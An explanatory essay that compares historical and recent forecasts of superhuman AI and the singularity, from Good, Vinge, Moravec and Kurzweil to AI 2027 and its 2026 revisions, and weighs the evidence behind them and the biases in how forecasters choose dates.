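In 1965 Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He expected it to need a very large artificial neural network, which now looks perceptive, but he did not derive the date from any trend.

Vinge based his 1993 forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware and allowed thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away.

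Moravec's forecasts are the most useful test, because the trend he projected and the critical level he assumed can be checked separately. In 1988 he projected when computers would match the brain's processing power, and used that to predict human-level AI by 2010. According to *Hans Moravec*, a repost of an Astral Codex Ten essay, he got the processing power almost exactly right. Human-level AI did not arrive by then, so his mistake was to treat that much computing power as sufficient.

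Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI tends to improve as fast as its researchers get better hardware, and he expected cheap machines to match the brain in the 2020s. He estimated the brain's computing power at about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second, by scaling up an estimate for the retina. In an article quoted by the Foresight Institute, he gave 2040 as the date for a freely moving robot with human intellectual abilities.

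In 2009 he wrote that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years, because cost reductions had slowed since 1990. A home computer then ran at about 10,000 MIPS, so the gap was a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. His new estimate implied a doubling every 18 to 27 months. Grace (2015) knew of no evidence for the slowdown and found hardware prices in line with his earlier estimates.

### From the price of computing to 2045

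Kurzweil extended the same kind of trend much further. His argument for 2045, mostly set out in *The Singularity Is Near*, has seven steps.

1. Computing gets cheaper along a smooth curve, and by about 2020 a $1,000 computer performs 10^16 calculations a second.
2. A human brain also performs about 10^16, so the computer matches one brain in processing power.
3. Processing power is useless without software, which takes until 2029 to reach human level.
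4. The price curve continues, and by the mid-2040s $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations a second.
5. The world spends about a trillion dollars a year on computing. That is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines perform 10^35.
6. Ten billion human brains together perform 10^26. Each year's new machines therefore have a billion times the capacity of all humanity.
7. A change that large is a singularity, so the singularity comes in 2045.

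The first six steps follow a smooth curve, and Kurzweil interprets the curve as a break only in the seventh. Nothing unusual happens to the price of computing in 2045. He chose a billion as the multiple that defines the singularity, and a different multiple would change the date. Going from 10^16 to 10^26 in 25 years requires a doubling every nine months. At that rate, a thousandfold change in the multiple moves the date by seven and a half years, so a million would give 2037 and a trillion 2052.

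An archived Wikipedia article, *Technological singularity*, describes a different landmark in Kurzweil's forecast, the point at which all computers together exceed all human brains. He placed this in the early 2030s but decided that it would not yet expand intelligence enough to count as the singularity.

Kurzweil's price curve continues smoothly through 2029, even though the feedback would be most likely to change in kind then, when machines become able to do research themselves. The later date doesn't depend on what those machines contribute.

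The hardware has fallen behind his schedule. In 2020, at the list price of Nvidia's RTX 3080 graphics card, $1,000 bought about 4 × 10^13 ordinary arithmetic operations a second, less than a two-hundredth of what he expected. By Moravec's lower estimate of the brain's computing power, that was almost half of what a brain can do. Slower growth would matter even more. With one doubling a year from 10^16 operations a second, step 4 would take 33 years instead of 25.

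The 2029 forecast is still open and is about an ability people can test. People will have to agree on what counts as a singularity before they can judge the 2045 forecast.

### Curves without a calendar

In Solomonoff's timetable, research becomes infinitely fast about eleven years after machines as able as computer scientists join it. That starting event had no date, so the timetable can't be overdue until people agree that the event has happened.

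In a 2000 paper, Hanson used the record of economic growth to forecast its next step. He found that each way of life had multiplied world output by a few hundred before a faster-growing one took over. He thought this weakly suggested that another might appear within the next century, with output doubling in a matter of days. Hanson could make this forecast without a theory of what causes the change, but that also means nobody can check whether the cause is on its way.

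Forecasts that growth will become infinite can fail well before their date. World population had fallen behind von Foerster's curve decades before November 2026, when the curve reached infinity. Roodman's median date of 2047 for infinite output deserves similar suspicion, since recent data had already pushed it back.

### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to model the feedback loop that the other forecasters left out or reduced to one equation. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of an imaginary AI company in detail from mid-2025 onwards. The milestones in its *Takeoff Forecast* include a superhuman coder, which does the programming in AI research as well as the best human, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all of AI research.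 Reaching each milestone speeds up work towards the next, and the scenario goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* is earlier than the group's median forecast. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, co-author Eli Lifland explained that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing started. By publication that median had moved to 2028, and the other authors expected the event later still. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the story as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile. The authors kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year. The most likely year can come well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

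Lifland's later forecast for an "automated coder" also has a long tail. This milestone is reached when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 he gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving by June 2027, a 50 percent chance by January 2030, and a 10 percent chance of arriving after October 2070.

### How the group calculates a date

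Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained a simple version of their method. It starts from how much AI speeds up programmers today and assumes that the extra speed (the speed-up minus 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. On these estimates, the extra speed has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

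The predicted date depends a good deal on the inputs. If the extra speed doubled every three and a half months, the date would be November 2027. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast today, at the upper end of what one METR study measured, it would be May 2029. METR thought that study's results were too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

Two other methods, based on the length of tasks AI can do and on company revenue, gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, since the same person chose the inputs for all three methods, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its authors might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

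Their median dates have moved both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's had slipped to late 2029 by the time the AI Futures Project published its *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median earlier, citing faster progress in coding.

| Forecast made | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
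| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row is for a harder milestone, so the final revision is larger than it looks.

People can check a detailed scenario before its main date arrives. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the climb to superintelligence, which takes a year in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

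A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the speed-up AI gives to research had reached only 17 percent of the predicted level, and that benchmark scores and data centre construction had raised the average. A respondent pointed out that AI company revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction. The critic's measure matters more for a forecast of runaway feedback, because faster research is part of the loop and revenue is at best an indirect sign of it. The AI Futures Project attributes part of the shortfall to its having overestimated the speed-up at the scenario's starting point.

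### The revision of November 2026

The group's latest change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on its capability index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

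In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined this with METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, and concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of that had been less than 4 percent under even the most aggressive version of their model. Their several extrapolations gave central dates for a superhuman AI researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028, and all of the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent.

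That is a large change to base mainly on one report about one company. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration factor from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, if AI caused 80 percent of the extra speed, the AI-driven factor would be only 1.24, which would not be surprising. Progress can also speed up without the loop gain exceeding 1.

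The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. This assumption makes sense for forecasters who want to know what is technically possible and who, in this case, are urging a pause. It may also make a missed date hard to score, because the forecasters could fairly point to any pause or new law as the reason.

Here are the main dates together, as they stand in December 2026.

| Method | Forecaster | Event | Date | Position |
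|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | Probably by 2000 | Missed |
| Trend | Moravec, 1988 | Human-level AI | 2010 | Missed |
| Trend | Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Trend | Moravec, 1998 | Cheap hardware equal to a brain | 2020s | Close, by his estimate of the brain |
| Trend | Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level software | 2029 | Open |
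| Trend | Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | Open, hardware behind schedule |
| Curve | Solomonoff, 1985 | Infinitely fast research, in the equations | About 11 years after machines match computer scientists | No agreed starting date |
| Curve | Hanson, 2000 | Economy doubling in days | Within a century | Open |
| Curve | Roodman, 2020 | Infinite output, in the equations | 2047 (median) | Open, growth below the model's path |
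| Loop | Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | Automated coding, then superintelligence | 2027 (most likely year) | Not yet due |
| Loop | Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Not yet due |

These forecasts are about when technology will reach a level of ability, an amount of computing or a rate of growth, not when the loop gain will pass 1. The forecasters assume or calculate that runaway feedback accompanies the milestone they chose.

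### Disagreement at the end of 2026

Recent forecasts seem to differ by decades, but some of the difference comes from asking about different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team | Probably 2027 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | The same | Under 50 percent in 2027 |
| OpenAI | An AI researcher able to advance deep learning | Target of March 2028 |
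| AI Impacts survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |

The two AI Impacts dates come from the same survey of AI researchers, who gave a date 56 years later when asked about occupations instead of tasks. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the people who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. The 1,580 respondents answered in December 2024 and probably include too few people from the leading companies.

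The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the AI Futures Project moved in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, though "not so far under". Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Ramez Naam disagrees more sharply in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The length of real tasks that AI could do at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the AI 2027 scenario or extrapolations from METR's chart had implied. Naam suspects that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. That concern also applies to the November revision, because METR's figure of 1.9 comes from benchmark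 scores. But he uses little or no data from Anthropic, so the companies may simply differ.

Laboratory leaders mostly say the feedback loop exists. In October 2026 the Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI ...", meaning recursive self-improvement, with researchers and models building the next models together. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, expected this to speed up progress further over the next twelve months. The newsletter The Random Archivist quotes both statements in *2027*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. None of the three claimed that the feedback had passed a critical strength.

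These leaders have products and shares to sell, but their recent forecasts have been more accurate than that might suggest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take between six and eighteen. Still, forecasting 18 months of progress is a different skill from predicting a runaway.

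### Dates and lifetimes

Some critics suspect that futurists predict the dates they hope for. A person who expects the singularity to end death has a reason to predict that it will come just before they would otherwise die. The writer Kevin Kelly named this pattern the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed it.

The famous forecasts look suspicious at first because most of them put the date in the forecaster's old age. Good was 84 when his deadline expired, and Vinge, who died in 2024, would have turned 86 in the last year of his range. Kurzweil will turn 97 in 2045 and hopes that medicine will keep him alive until then. Moravec, however, was 61 when his first date arrived.

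A few well-known cases prove little. A date within the forecaster's lifetime is not in itself evidence of bias, because someone aged 40 who predicts anything for the next 40 years will probably name a date they could live to see. Comparing forecasters of different ages is a better test. If forecasters choose dates they hope to live to see, 70-year-olds should tend to name dates fifteen years away and 30-year-olds dates about fifty years away.

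*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) compared 95 dated predictions of human-level AI with the forecasters' life expectancies and found no sign of the law. A later review by AI Impacts also concluded that the law probably doesn't hold for human-level AI.

Armstrong and Sotala did find that more than a third of the forecasters put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and that the experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. A date that far ahead is soon enough to interest people, but few will remember to check it. Platt's complaint to Vinge fits this pattern better than the theory about lifetimes does.

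People who expect something dramatic soon are also more likely to volunteer forecasts. Surveying a whole group reduces this problem, though people can still decline to answer. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. If the date had moved a year later each year, the wait would have stayed the same. If researchers had tied the date to their own lifetimes, eight years of ageing would explain at most eight of the 27 years by which the wait shrank.
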